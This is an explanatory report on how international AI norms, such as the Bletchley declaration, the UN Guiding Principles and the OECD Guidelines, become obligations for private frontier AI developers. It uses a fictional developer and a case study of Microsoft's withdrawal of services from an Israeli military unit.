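# How agreements between states become obligations for private AI developers

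## How an agreement between states can reach a company

Governments have been agreeing on standards for artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s, in treaties, summit declarations and codes of conduct. These standards are interstate norms, meaning rules of conduct that states have agreed on, whether or not they are legally binding. Many of them concern systems built by private companies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead among US developers. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and in China DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. An agreement between governments does not by itself oblige them to do anything.

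Under one norm, a developer should test a model before release for severe risks, such as helping someone mount a major cyberattack or build a biological weapon. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, in England. It assigned the developers of the most powerful systems a particular responsibility for safety, including testing, but a developer that ignored it would have broken no law.

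### Why the agreement stops at the state

A treaty binds those who consent to it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on a duty only if the parties meant to create one and the state accepts it in writing. These articles concern states, and a company is not a "third state". It is further removed from a treaty than an outside state is, because it ordinarily cannot join. There are exceptions, since investment treaties give companies rights and international criminal law puts duties on individuals, but a treaty that placed a testing duty directly on an AI company would be unusual. A declaration does not legally bind even the governments that sign it.

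Some constitutions make a ratified treaty part of domestic law automatically. Even in those countries, a court needs a rule definite enough to apply to a private party, and an instruction to governments to "adopt measures" is not definite enough.

The gap matters more for AI than for technologies such as nuclear weapons, which the state usually owns. The location of the companies also matters. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. Reynolds said that frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China, and warned that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it legislated alone. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. A government can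 therefore favour a norm, and even promote it abroad, while declining to impose it at home.

### Two meanings of "due diligence"

International law requires states, including a company's home state, to take reasonable steps against harm that private actors under their control may cause. Lawyers call this duty due diligence.

The main authority for a state's duty to prevent activities on its territory from harming other states is now a July 2025 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, on what states owe one another over greenhouse gases. The opinion built on older cases, including *Corfu Channel* (1949) and *Pulp Mills* (2010). In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. In *Pulp Mills*, a dispute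 between Argentina and Uruguay over a river they share, it held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from doing significant damage to another state's environment.

This is a duty of conduct, which a state breaches by failing to take measures within its power, not merely because harm occurs. How much it must do depends on the facts, including current scientific knowledge, the relevant international standards and the state's own capacity. Passing a law may not be enough, because the judges also expect "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing it.

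In its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies' emissions, so nobody needs to show that a company was acting on the state's behalf. The court was responding to some governments' argument that they could not answer for what private companies emit. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* collects several passages in which the opinion touches on business. In those passages too, the duty falls on the state, which must then regulate the firm.

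Applying this to AI requires an analogy, which has weak points. The opinion is advisory. The duty it applies protects the environment, so a case about an AI-assisted cyberattack would have to rely on the broader principle in *Corfu Channel*. The judges also called the standard for climate "stringent" partly because the risk is "indisputably established", which is not true of catastrophic risk from AI. The structure of the duty therefore carries over fairly well, but how strict it would be for AI is an open question.

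*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' obligation to regulate AI, reaches a similar conclusion from human rights law. It concedes that human rights law applies directly to private developers only to a limited extent, but argues that states must still take precautions to protect the right to life, whoever designs the system. The paper treats how much evidence is needed to trigger that obligation as the core issue. This seems right, since a government that doubts the threat will also doubt that it is obliged to act.

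Bonnitcha and McCorquodale's *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles* distinguishes two meanings of the term. For a business, due diligence is a process for managing risks to itself, such as checking a takeover target's contracts, debts, tax position and possible lawsuits before buying it. For a human rights lawyer, it is an outside standard for judging whether someone took enough care, with roots in the Roman figure of the prudent head of a household. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, draw on both meanings for corporate due diligence. They ask each company to run a continuing process to look for harm to other people, and to prevent, reduce and account for the harm it finds.

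Bonnitcha and McCorquodale think the Principles switch between the two meanings and so leave it unclear when a company owes a remedy. On their reading, whether a company took enough care should matter only for harm that third parties do. If the company itself infringes someone's rights, it is responsible however careful it was. John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, rejected this reading in *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles* (2017), a reply under the same title. He objected to viewing companies through rules made for states, and argued that the change would leave multinationals with fewer duties to put things right.

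Because of this distinction, whether an AI developer acted responsibly and whether its government met its own duty must be judged on separate evidence. A developer might test every model thoroughly while its government fails in its duty because it never required or supervised any testing. A government can also pass a sensible law and enforce it carefully, and a company may still deceive the inspectors.

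### Four routes to the company

The most direct route is for a state to pass a law, which makes testing before release a duty that a regulator or court can enforce, or to require a licence, which makes testing a condition of permission to release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers three US states, California, New York and Illinois, that have enacted laws on frontier AI. These laws centre on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they will do at set danger levels. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's law as relying on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. In the process, a norm that developers test before release becomes something closer to a requirement that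 they explain how they test and be ready to show it.

The federal government has not enacted a general testing law. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of June 2026, told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that nothing in that part authorises a mandatory licence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would go further and let the government block a dangerous model, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. A government can also require an export licence, an older kind of permission, before a company sends a controlled item, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or users.

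Soft law is addressed to companies directly, without going through a legislature. It consists of written standards that governments endorse but no court directly enforces. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, includes in this category the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a set of recommendations from governments to companies that operate across borders. The Council interprets the Principles as calling on AI companies to assess and reduce human rights risks from design through to deployment, which includes testing before release. But the Principles fit AI only loosely, because they refer to adverse impacts on human rights, and someone has to work out what that means for a model that might find flaws in a power grid's software. Soft law can also lead to legislation. In a 2016 recommendation, the Council asked its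 member states to encourage, "or, where appropriate, require", corporate due diligence.

A third way is for companies to make pledges to governments, as they did at the Seoul summit in 2024. A pledge can name the company, what it will do and sometimes the date, which soft law rarely does. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". Breaking such a promise carries no penalty in itself, but it may have legal consequences, because a company that says it tests and does not may have misled its customers or investors. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments,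 and to check them against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

The last route is for a buyer, lender or investor to make compliance a term of the deal, for example by requiring a test report before signing a contract. The clearest precedent lies outside AI. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale note that the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, and the Equator Principles, a standard for lending to large projects, both included human rights due diligence in their requirements, modelled on the UN text. A mining company's loan documents would then contain the norm, even if the company had never thought about the UN.

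Comparable terms for AI seem to be scarce. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, notes that new weapons must pass safety reviews and independent testing before they are fielded. It finds no equivalent rules for AI, even though the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing in commercial systems. The proposal is an advocacy document, so the contrast may be overdrawn. A powerful buyer also does not necessarily press for the norm. The Center for American Progress describes a long fight in which the Department of Defense, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, has sought to label the company a "supply chain risk". The department used its considerable leverage over the company, but not to press for testing before release.

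In practice the routes overlap. The White House accord, for example, suggests that turning its steps into law over time may make sense.

### Four grades of evidence

Suppose a developer has accepted the testing norm by one of these routes. What it then does can leave four grades of evidence:

- Declared: the company has endorsed the norm, and outsiders can confirm nothing beyond the endorsement. Such a norm is declaratory.
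- Disclosed: the company has published its policy or its test results, so there is something to read, but it is the company's own account.
- Checked: someone outside the company, with enough access to find a failure, has confirmed that the tests took place.
- Enforced: an authority attaches a penalty to failure, such as a fine or a blocked release, and is willing to impose it.

Each grade applies to a particular act. A law that fines a company for not publishing its safety framework enforces publication, but the testing described in the framework may still be graded no higher than "disclosed". Hiring an auditor and passing an audit are likewise separate acts. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. By January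 2027, the public may be able to confirm that the auditors were hired without being able to confirm anything about the models.

A check can also happen out of public view. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without releasing it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Under such an arrangement, government testers may know a good deal about a model, but nobody else can tell how thorough the tests were.

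A hypothetical case shows why some acts count for more than others. In February, a summit adopts the testing norm. In May, a developer called Halden publishes a policy promising to test every model. In September, a telecoms company offers Halden $40 million for immediate use of a model that has not finished its tests. Halden refuses, and the telecoms company complains to the press.

Suppose nine in ten developers that take the norm seriously would publish a policy like Halden's, and that seven in ten indifferent ones would too, because a policy is easy to publish and reassures customers. An observer who began at even odds should then put the chance that Halden is serious at about 56%. Suppose also that four in ten serious developers would turn down a sale like this one, against one in ten indifferent ones. Starting again from even odds, the refusal alone would raise the chance to 80%. These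 numbers are made up, but the refusal is stronger evidence than the policy because an indifferent company seldom gives up $40 million, and because someone outside the company witnessed it.

A delayed release works much the same way, since it costs revenue and may let a rival release first. It is a little weaker because companies also delay models over bugs and chip shortages, so an observer needs some record of the reason.

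### Whether the norm caused the conduct

A costly act that outsiders can confirm counts as a verifiable conduct change only if it began after the norm and the norm is a plausible cause of it.

Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. They also reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. This timing makes it harder to credit the accord with these actions, but it does not rule out the accord's influence, because a company may act early on a promise it knows it is about to make.

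A company may do what a norm calls for without being influenced by it. Another law may already require the same conduct. Large customers may insist on testing because they do not want to install a model that leaks their data, and a company may publish a safety framework because its competitors have. Comparing the company with developers that never accepted the norm can help separate these explanations. If those developers began testing at the same time and in the same way, the norm probably had little effect. The norm is a more likely cause if the conduct follows a peculiarity of the text, such as a deadline or an unusual definition, that customers and competitors had no reason to choose.

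The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 shows how hard this can be even with good evidence. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing the model first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch, so what it would otherwise have done is also on record. The broad release was approved on 8 July.

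OpenAI's delay came after the June executive order, which set out a voluntary framework. But on 12 June, between the order and the launch, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the controls and had no choice but to take the models offline, whereas OpenAI presented its own limited launch as voluntary. The Center for American Progress sees Anthropic's treatment as an implicit threat to every later developer. This is an inference about motive from a critic of the administration, but it is hard to dismiss because OpenAI launched two weeks after the controls. OpenAI would have limited its launch in the same way whether it wanted to cooperate or feared similar controls, and neither motive required it to be following an agreement between states.

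## The UN Guiding Principles and human rights due diligence

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) apply to every business, whatever its size, sector, location or ownership, so they cover AI companies even though they do not mention artificial intelligence. By their own terms, they create no new obligations in international law. Any force they have comes from duties states already had and from the companies and legislatures that have since adopted parts of them.

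### Duties, responsibilities and remedies

The 31 Principles fall into three groups, usually called pillars. One pillar is the state's duty to protect, which requires a government to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress human rights abuse by businesses within its territory or jurisdiction. Like the duty that the International Court of Justice described for climate harm, this is a standard of conduct. According to the Principles, the law in 2011 generally did not require governments to regulate what their companies did abroad, but generally allowed them to. Governments therefore have a lot of discretion when a domestic developer sells to police forces and ministries in dozens of other countries. Under Principle 6, governments should also promote respect for human rights among the companies they buy from, including through contract terms.

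Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. This is a standard of expected conduct, while legal liability still depends mostly on national law. The responsibility applies even where the local government is unwilling or unable to protect human rights, and obeying local law is not enough to meet it. Each company should have a policy commitment approved at its most senior level, a due diligence process, and a way to remedy any harm it causes or contributes to.

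The remaining pillar is access to remedy. Someone harmed by a company should have a place to seek redress, such as a court, a public body like the complaints offices under the OECD Guidelines, or a channel the company runs itself. In a report on technology companies, the United Nations adds that a credible complaints channel also helps the company, because complaints are one way to learn how its products affect people.

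### Licensing a model to a police force

The due diligence process has four steps: assess, act, track and communicate. The OECD's version has six steps but covers mostly the same things. Suppose a police force wants to license a model from Halden, the fictional developer that turned down the telecoms company. The model would read incident reports and suggest addresses for officers to visit.

Halden should assess the possible harm before it signs, because the terms of a contract can raise or lower the risk. Under Principle 18, the company needs to understand specific impacts on specific people, so a general worry about bias is not enough. Halden has to find out who lives at these addresses and which of their rights are at stake. It should consult them or, if it cannot, people who know their situation, such as defence lawyers or a local rights group. Halden might also run the model on old reports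 and find that it flags 6% of homes in one district but 2% in another with a similar record of incidents. It should repeat the assessment whenever the product or the setting changes, for example if the force wants to add live camera footage.

Halden then has to act on what it found, which means giving the problem to somebody with the budget and authority to change or stop the sale. The right action depends on how Halden is involved in the harm:

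- Halden causes a harm when its own conduct infringes someone's rights. If it secretly keeps witness statements that pass through its servers and trains its next model on them, it should stop and put things right.
- Halden contributes to a harm if it delivers the address model without fixing the gap between the districts or telling the police about it, and officers then act on the list. It should end its own contribution, press the force to deal with the rest, and take part in the remedy.
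- Halden is directly linked to a harm if the force uses an ordinary Halden chatbot, in breach of the licence, to list people who attended a protest. It should try to prevent or reduce the harm, but nobody expects it to provide the remedy.

When the police cause the harm, what Halden should do depends largely on its leverage, meaning its ability to change what they do. If the model runs on Halden's servers, Halden can set limits, look for misuse and cut off access. If the force runs a copy on its own machines, Halden may be unable to see how it is used and have only the contract to rely on. A company without leverage should try to gain some, perhaps by acting with other suppliers. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship, after asking whether leaving would itself hurt people.

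Contributing to a harm is hard to distinguish from being linked to it, and the difference matters because only a contributor owes a remedy. If Halden learns about the protest list in March and renews the licence unchanged in June, it is arguably contributing to the harm. The Principles set no date or threshold for when a linked company becomes a contributor, so a developer has some room to classify itself as only linked.

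Tracking means checking whether the response worked, using both numbers (such as how often officers visit flagged homes and find nothing) and feedback from the residents. Finally, Halden should communicate enough for an outsider to judge whether its response was adequate, without endangering anyone or revealing legitimate commercial secrets. Where the risk of harm is severe, it should report formally. The process calls for a company to disclose its conduct but does not oblige it to let anyone check what it discloses.

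### What UN bodies ask of AI companies and governments

The UN human rights office started its B-Tech project in 2019 to work out what the Principles mean for technology companies. According to the United Nations, the project has issued papers on all three pillars and runs a group in which companies learn from one another. The office interprets a technology company's own activities to include designing, developing and licensing a product. A flaw that Halden trained into its model therefore results from Halden's own activities, no matter who later uses the model.

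The office returned to the subject in 2025 with a report on how states and the companies that design, develop and implement AI can apply the Principles, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a separate panel of independent experts, studied states and businesses that buy or use AI without developing it. Its report, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), draws on interviews, consultations and more than 75 written submissions. The report deals mainly with "narrow" systems built for particular tasks, so it is more useful to the police force in the example than to Halden. The experts counted over 1,000 AI-related standards and over 50 governance initiatives, yet found significant gaps in the law on buying and using AI. They also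 pointed out that the EU's AI Act lets companies export systems that it bans inside the EU.

According to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), the experts called on businesses to carry out robust due diligence, disclose their use of AI and its risks, and set up complaint channels. They also favoured shifting the burden of proof to AI providers, which could matter more than the other measures. If officers keep visiting a man's home, he cannot show how the model scored his address, but Halden could look it up.

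In June 2026 the human rights office published another report, this one about governments. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes the report's central concept as human rights due diligence, applied to states' obligations throughout the life of an AI system. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* adds that the office wants these checks to be continuous, and singles out policing, welfare, migration and military use as high-risk. A process designed for companies has thus become a way for governments to meet their own duty. A police force that follows this advice would have to do its own assessment of the address model rather than simply rely on Halden's.

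This guidance can still produce little more than paperwork. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), an account of a B-Tech panel in Geneva that July, describes due diligence becoming a compliance exercise that ends before the product arrives. The OECD responded at the panel that companies already have the framework they need and that the problem is implementation and enforcement. That seems right for developers, since the UN has already told them in some detail what to do.

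### What companies disclose

The largest dataset on company practice comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, which published its results in Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). The dataset covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and draws on public disclosures and survey responses, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* adds that about 44% of the companies had an AI strategy, but only 10% had publicly committed to an AI governance framework. According to Thomson Reuters' summary of the findings, 72% did no AI impact assessment, and fewer than one in ten did an ethical or human rights assessment.

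These figures measure what companies disclose, so a company that assesses its systems but does not mention it in the survey looks the same as one that does nothing. The sample also consists mostly of businesses that use AI. Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers* reports that 1,279 of the firms, or 43%, were Asian, and that only 7% of these Asian firms disclosed any measures to protect workers from AI-related harm.

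The 72% figure would hardly change if the leading frontier developers all started publishing impact assessments. The Center for American Progress named eight such developers, and even if the sample included all of them, they would make up less than 0.3% of it. The data are good evidence that the Principles have not become routine across business, but they provide almost no information about OpenAI or DeepSeek.

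The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that 38% of major technology companies publish ethical AI principles, and that none disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments, which are formal studies of how a product or operation may affect people's rights. Microsoft seems to be an exception, because its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* refers to a public human rights statement, an annual report, and a published executive summary of an impact assessment of generative AI. The Alliance may have done its research before that summary appeared, or may not count a summary as results.

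Meta and Google have also publicly committed to the Guiding Principles, Meta in its 2021 corporate human rights policy. Both have released outside assessments of particular activities, including Facebook's role in Myanmar and a Google tool for recognising celebrities' faces. Those assessments predate the companies' current AI models and cover different risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made their best-known public commitments in safety frameworks and usage policies. These overlap with human rights (a ban on mass surveillance protects privacy, for example), but safety frameworks concentrate on extreme dangers such as biological weapons. An assessment under Principle 18 should take every internationally recognised right as its reference point, including the right to equal treatment, which the address model threatens. A developer with a thorough safety framework may not have assessed threats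 to equal treatment at all.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft, which says it follows the Guiding Principles, withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of the Israeli military. Because the company gave up business with a government customer, the case is a better test of the Principles' influence than a policy document.

Early in 2025, press reports about the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, set off employee protests. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review, with additional fact-finding by an outside firm, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. On 6 August, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence branch,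 was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, it announced that it had disabled the services involved.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, based the decision on privacy and on the company's terms of service, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith did not mention the Guiding Principles. He wrote that Microsoft had applied its rule against mass surveillance for more than two decades, which would make the rule older than the Principles.

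But the terms of service already forbade this in May, when the first review found nothing wrong. By September, Microsoft had new information. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources with information Microsoft could not get because it does not open customers' files in such an inquiry. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) also credits outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than criticism from staff. It suggests that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed employees told reviewers the least. It also mentions that Microsoft may have had a different motive, since the data sat on European servers and exposed the company to EU law.

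IHRB may give the staff too little credit. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* reports that a dozen employees were fired or arrested after protests, and Microsoft cited employees' concerns as a reason for the first review. Still, Microsoft had not cut off any services after months of protest, and it did so seven weeks after The Guardian's article.

The Principles may have contributed indirectly. Microsoft says it builds human rights into its contracts and sales procedures, and a company without such terms would have had less to enforce. Microsoft's final account, which The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) covered in early June, presents the investigation as part of due diligence under the Principles, but it came more than eight months after the decision. IHRB contrasts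 Microsoft with Palantir, a US data company that faced similar warnings and kept its partnership with Israel. The Principles apply equally to both companies, so they cannot explain the difference. Most likely, the press caused the withdrawal and the terms of service supplied the grounds. EU privacy law may have added urgency.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also suggests that a developer can hold a position on human rights, even to its own detriment, without basing it on the Principles. According to IHRB, the company refused in February 2026 to accept contract wording that allowed "any lawful use" of its models, because it read this as permitting fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the necessary regulation did not exist.

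The withdrawal may not have helped the people under surveillance much. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian's report that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplied other products to the Israeli defence ministry, including for security and military purposes.

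Outsiders also depend heavily on Microsoft's account. Covington is a separate firm, but Microsoft hired it and decided what to publish. In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations asked the company to release the findings. Microsoft published a summary the following month. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* objects that nobody examined the contents of the military's data, and that the summary leaves out staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

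In that summary, Microsoft listed five follow-up steps. It is changing how it reviews national security contracts before signing them and re-examining how it handles security clearances in some countries. It will review its policies periodically as circumstances change, with more attention to conflict zones, and give employees clearer guidance. Employees can also now report concerns anonymously through a new channel. These steps, particularly the attention to conflict zones, are much closer to the Principles than the withdrawal was, but so far the only evidence for them is the company's own account.

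None of the five offers anything to the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded. According to IHRB, Microsoft engineers in Israel worked directly with the unit to adapt Azure to its needs. If so, Microsoft arguably contributed to the harm, and under the Principles a company that contributes to harm should help remedy it.

### Making the process compulsory

France turned due diligence into a general legal duty in 2017. Its vigilance law applies to companies based in France that have at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. Each must publish and carry out a plan for finding and preventing serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment. The plan covers the company, its subsidiaries, and the suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established relationship. Anyone with a legitimate interest can give the company formal notice and,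 after three months, ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can sue for damage that a proper plan would have prevented. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal group, to improve its plan. Germany has had a similar law since 2023, which a public agency enforces.

Both laws focus mainly on suppliers, which suits clothing and minerals better than AI, where much of the harm comes from what customers do with it. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, had a few hundred employees in 2025, far below the French law's threshold.

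The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 on corporate sustainability due diligence* (2024) was meant to extend the duty across the bloc. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) narrowed it before any company had to comply. Under the amended text, a company first broadly surveys where harm is most likely and most severe, using reasonably available information, and then studies those areas in depth. It must prevent or reduce the harm it finds, run a complaints procedure, report publicly, and review its measures at least every five years. As a last resort, it must suspend the business relationship involved if the law governing the contract allows, unless suspension would do clearly more harm than it prevents.

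National authorities will be able to investigate companies and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be more than $8 billion for a company with Microsoft's 2025 revenue. The amendment removed the EU-wide rule on when a company is liable to victims, so whether victims can sue now depends on national law. Member states have until July 2028 to pass the necessary legislation and must apply most of it from July 2029.

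The 2026 amendment also raised the size thresholds, which a company must meet for two financial years in a row to be covered. A company formed in the EU must now have more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. For a company formed elsewhere, the only threshold is €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU.

Microsoft is almost certainly covered. Its revenue exceeded $280 billion in the financial year to June 2025, and it would meet the threshold if less than 1% of that came from EU customers. OpenAI is less certain. Press reports put its 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, of which roughly 13% would have to come from the EU. But the test will use figures from later years, and the share required will fall as OpenAI's revenue grows. Mistral would have to pass both tests for EU companies, and its 2025 workforce was too small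 to pass the employee test, whatever its sales. For now, the directive is more likely to cover large American developers than the leading European one.

Even if the directive covers Halden, it may not cover Halden's deal with the police. The duty extends to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". On the customer side, that chain includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. A police force that uses a model for its own purposes does none of these. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology*, campaigners asked the EU to include how customers use technology, but the final definition does not. The Principles are broader, because they cover harm directly linked to a company's products through any business relationship.

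A lawyer could still argue that designing a biased model and running it on Halden's servers are both part of Halden's own operations. No court has yet ruled on that argument, and it would be weaker if the police misused a sound model on their own machines. Member states may not add to the core of the general process, but the amended directive lets them pass stricter rules for specific products, services or situations. A government could therefore still require due diligence on AI sold to the police.

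## The OECD Guidelines and their complaints system

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, has had a code of conduct for multinational companies since June 1976. Its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises call for much the same due diligence as the UN Guiding Principles but cover more ground, including the environment, bribery, competition and tax. They also have a complaints system, which the Principles lack. Anyone can complain about a company to a government office, which may publish a finding that the company did not follow the Guidelines.

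### Duties for governments, recommendations for companies

Fifty-two governments take part, including the United States but not China. Some, such as Egypt and Kazakhstan, are not OECD members. According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), an annual report on the system, each government must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints that companies have not followed them. A decision of the OECD's governing council, cited in the OECD's *National Contact Point Reporting Questionnaire 2025*, requires these offices to report on their work.

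Companies have no legal duty to follow the Guidelines. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) describes them as voluntary principles and treats legal liability as a separate question from the recommendation to follow them. A company's first obligation is to obey the law of the countries where it operates. If that law conflicts with the Guidelines, the company should follow the Guidelines as far as the law allows.

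Governments have committed to one another to maintain National Contact Points, but a developer has no commitment to follow the Guidelines unless it makes one itself. A National Contact Point can still find that a developer has failed to meet the Guidelines, because governments recommend them to every multinational that operates in or from their territory, whether or not it has endorsed them.

Legislatures can give parts of the Guidelines more force. The OECD has counted 21 legislative measures on human rights, labour and environmental due diligence in 11 jurisdictions, and reports that more governments now refer to its standards in their rules and policies. The EU directive on due diligence, for example, sets out much the same steps as the Guidelines.

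Governments revised the Guidelines in 2023. The new text calls on companies to carry out due diligence on harm related to science, technology and innovation, and to anticipate harm that new technologies might do. According to OECD Watch's *What's new targeted update strengthens OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*, the new text also makes clear that companies must look at what happens after a sale, including harm that users cause. OECD Watch is a network of civil society groups that monitors the Guidelines and campaigned for these changes. A police force's use of Halden's address model therefore falls within the Guidelines, though the EU directive probably leaves it out. If Halden wanted to drop the police as a customer, it should first consult the people this might affect.

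### Six steps for a company that trains models

The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* applies all this to AI. It builds on the work of an expert group with more than 100 members from governments, companies, unions and civil society. The OECD's committees approved it in January 2026, and Freshfields, a law firm, dates its publication to 19 February.

The OECD divides companies into three groups. Suppliers provide what goes into an AI system, such as data, code, chips, cloud computing and money. Developers and operators design, train, test, release and run the systems. Users are businesses of any kind, from banks to manufacturers, that rely on AI in their work. A company can belong to several groups, as Microsoft does when it rents out computing power, trains models and uses AI in its own products. Separate guidance covers the mining and manufacturing needed to make the chips.

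Most of the advice is for developers and operators. Suppose Halden is about to train a model that may be unusually good at biology. Step 1 is to build due diligence into the company's policies and management. Halden would put a senior manager in charge, give its board oversight, give staff ways to report concerns, and track incidents. It would also set risk thresholds, which are combinations of severity and likelihood that trigger a deeper check or a particular response. This resembles a safety framework, but it applies to every kind of harm, and the company chooses the thresholds.

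Step 2 is to identify and assess the harm. Halden would begin with a broad survey that includes foreseeable misuse. The OECD lists uses that other frameworks treat as high-risk, including those that make biological weapons easier to develop, so this model would need closer assessment. Halden should test the model against deliberate attack and consult outside experts and people the model might affect. It should also consider dangers before release, such as theft of the model or misuse by Halden's own staff.

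Halden would then rank the harms by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. An engineered epidemic is severe in all three respects, even if it is unlikely. The OECD would still expect Halden to monitor milder but more likely harms, such as bad medical advice, as well as the epidemic.

Halden also has to decide whether it caused, contributed to or is linked to each harm, the three categories in the UN Principles. The OECD illustrates these with scenarios. In one, an employer with a reported record of illegal union-busting buys software that scans workers' emails and camera footage for signs of discontent. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked safeguards and the buyer's record was a warning sign. In another, a university gets the same software for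 a productivity study but secretly uses it on its own staff. The seller has not contributed to that harm, because nothing about the stated purpose or the customer was a warning sign.

These scenarios give a developer less room than the UN Principles do to classify itself as merely linked to a harm. But the OECD, like the UN Principles, sets no deadline after which a linked company that does nothing becomes a contributor.

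The most specific advice is in step 3, which is to stop, prevent or reduce the harm. Halden should check its training data, hire or assign people to attack the model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), and protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If it is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned size, it could train a smaller or weaker one. It could release the model in stages, check who its customers are, limit how many answers each can get per hour, or refuse some customers. A response plan written before the release would set out what triggers a correction, who decides, and whether the plan is binding.

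If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the OECD considers it important for the company to stop development as well as deployment until it can manage the risk. This is strong advice for a voluntary text, but Halden would itself judge whether harm was imminent and when the risk was under control.

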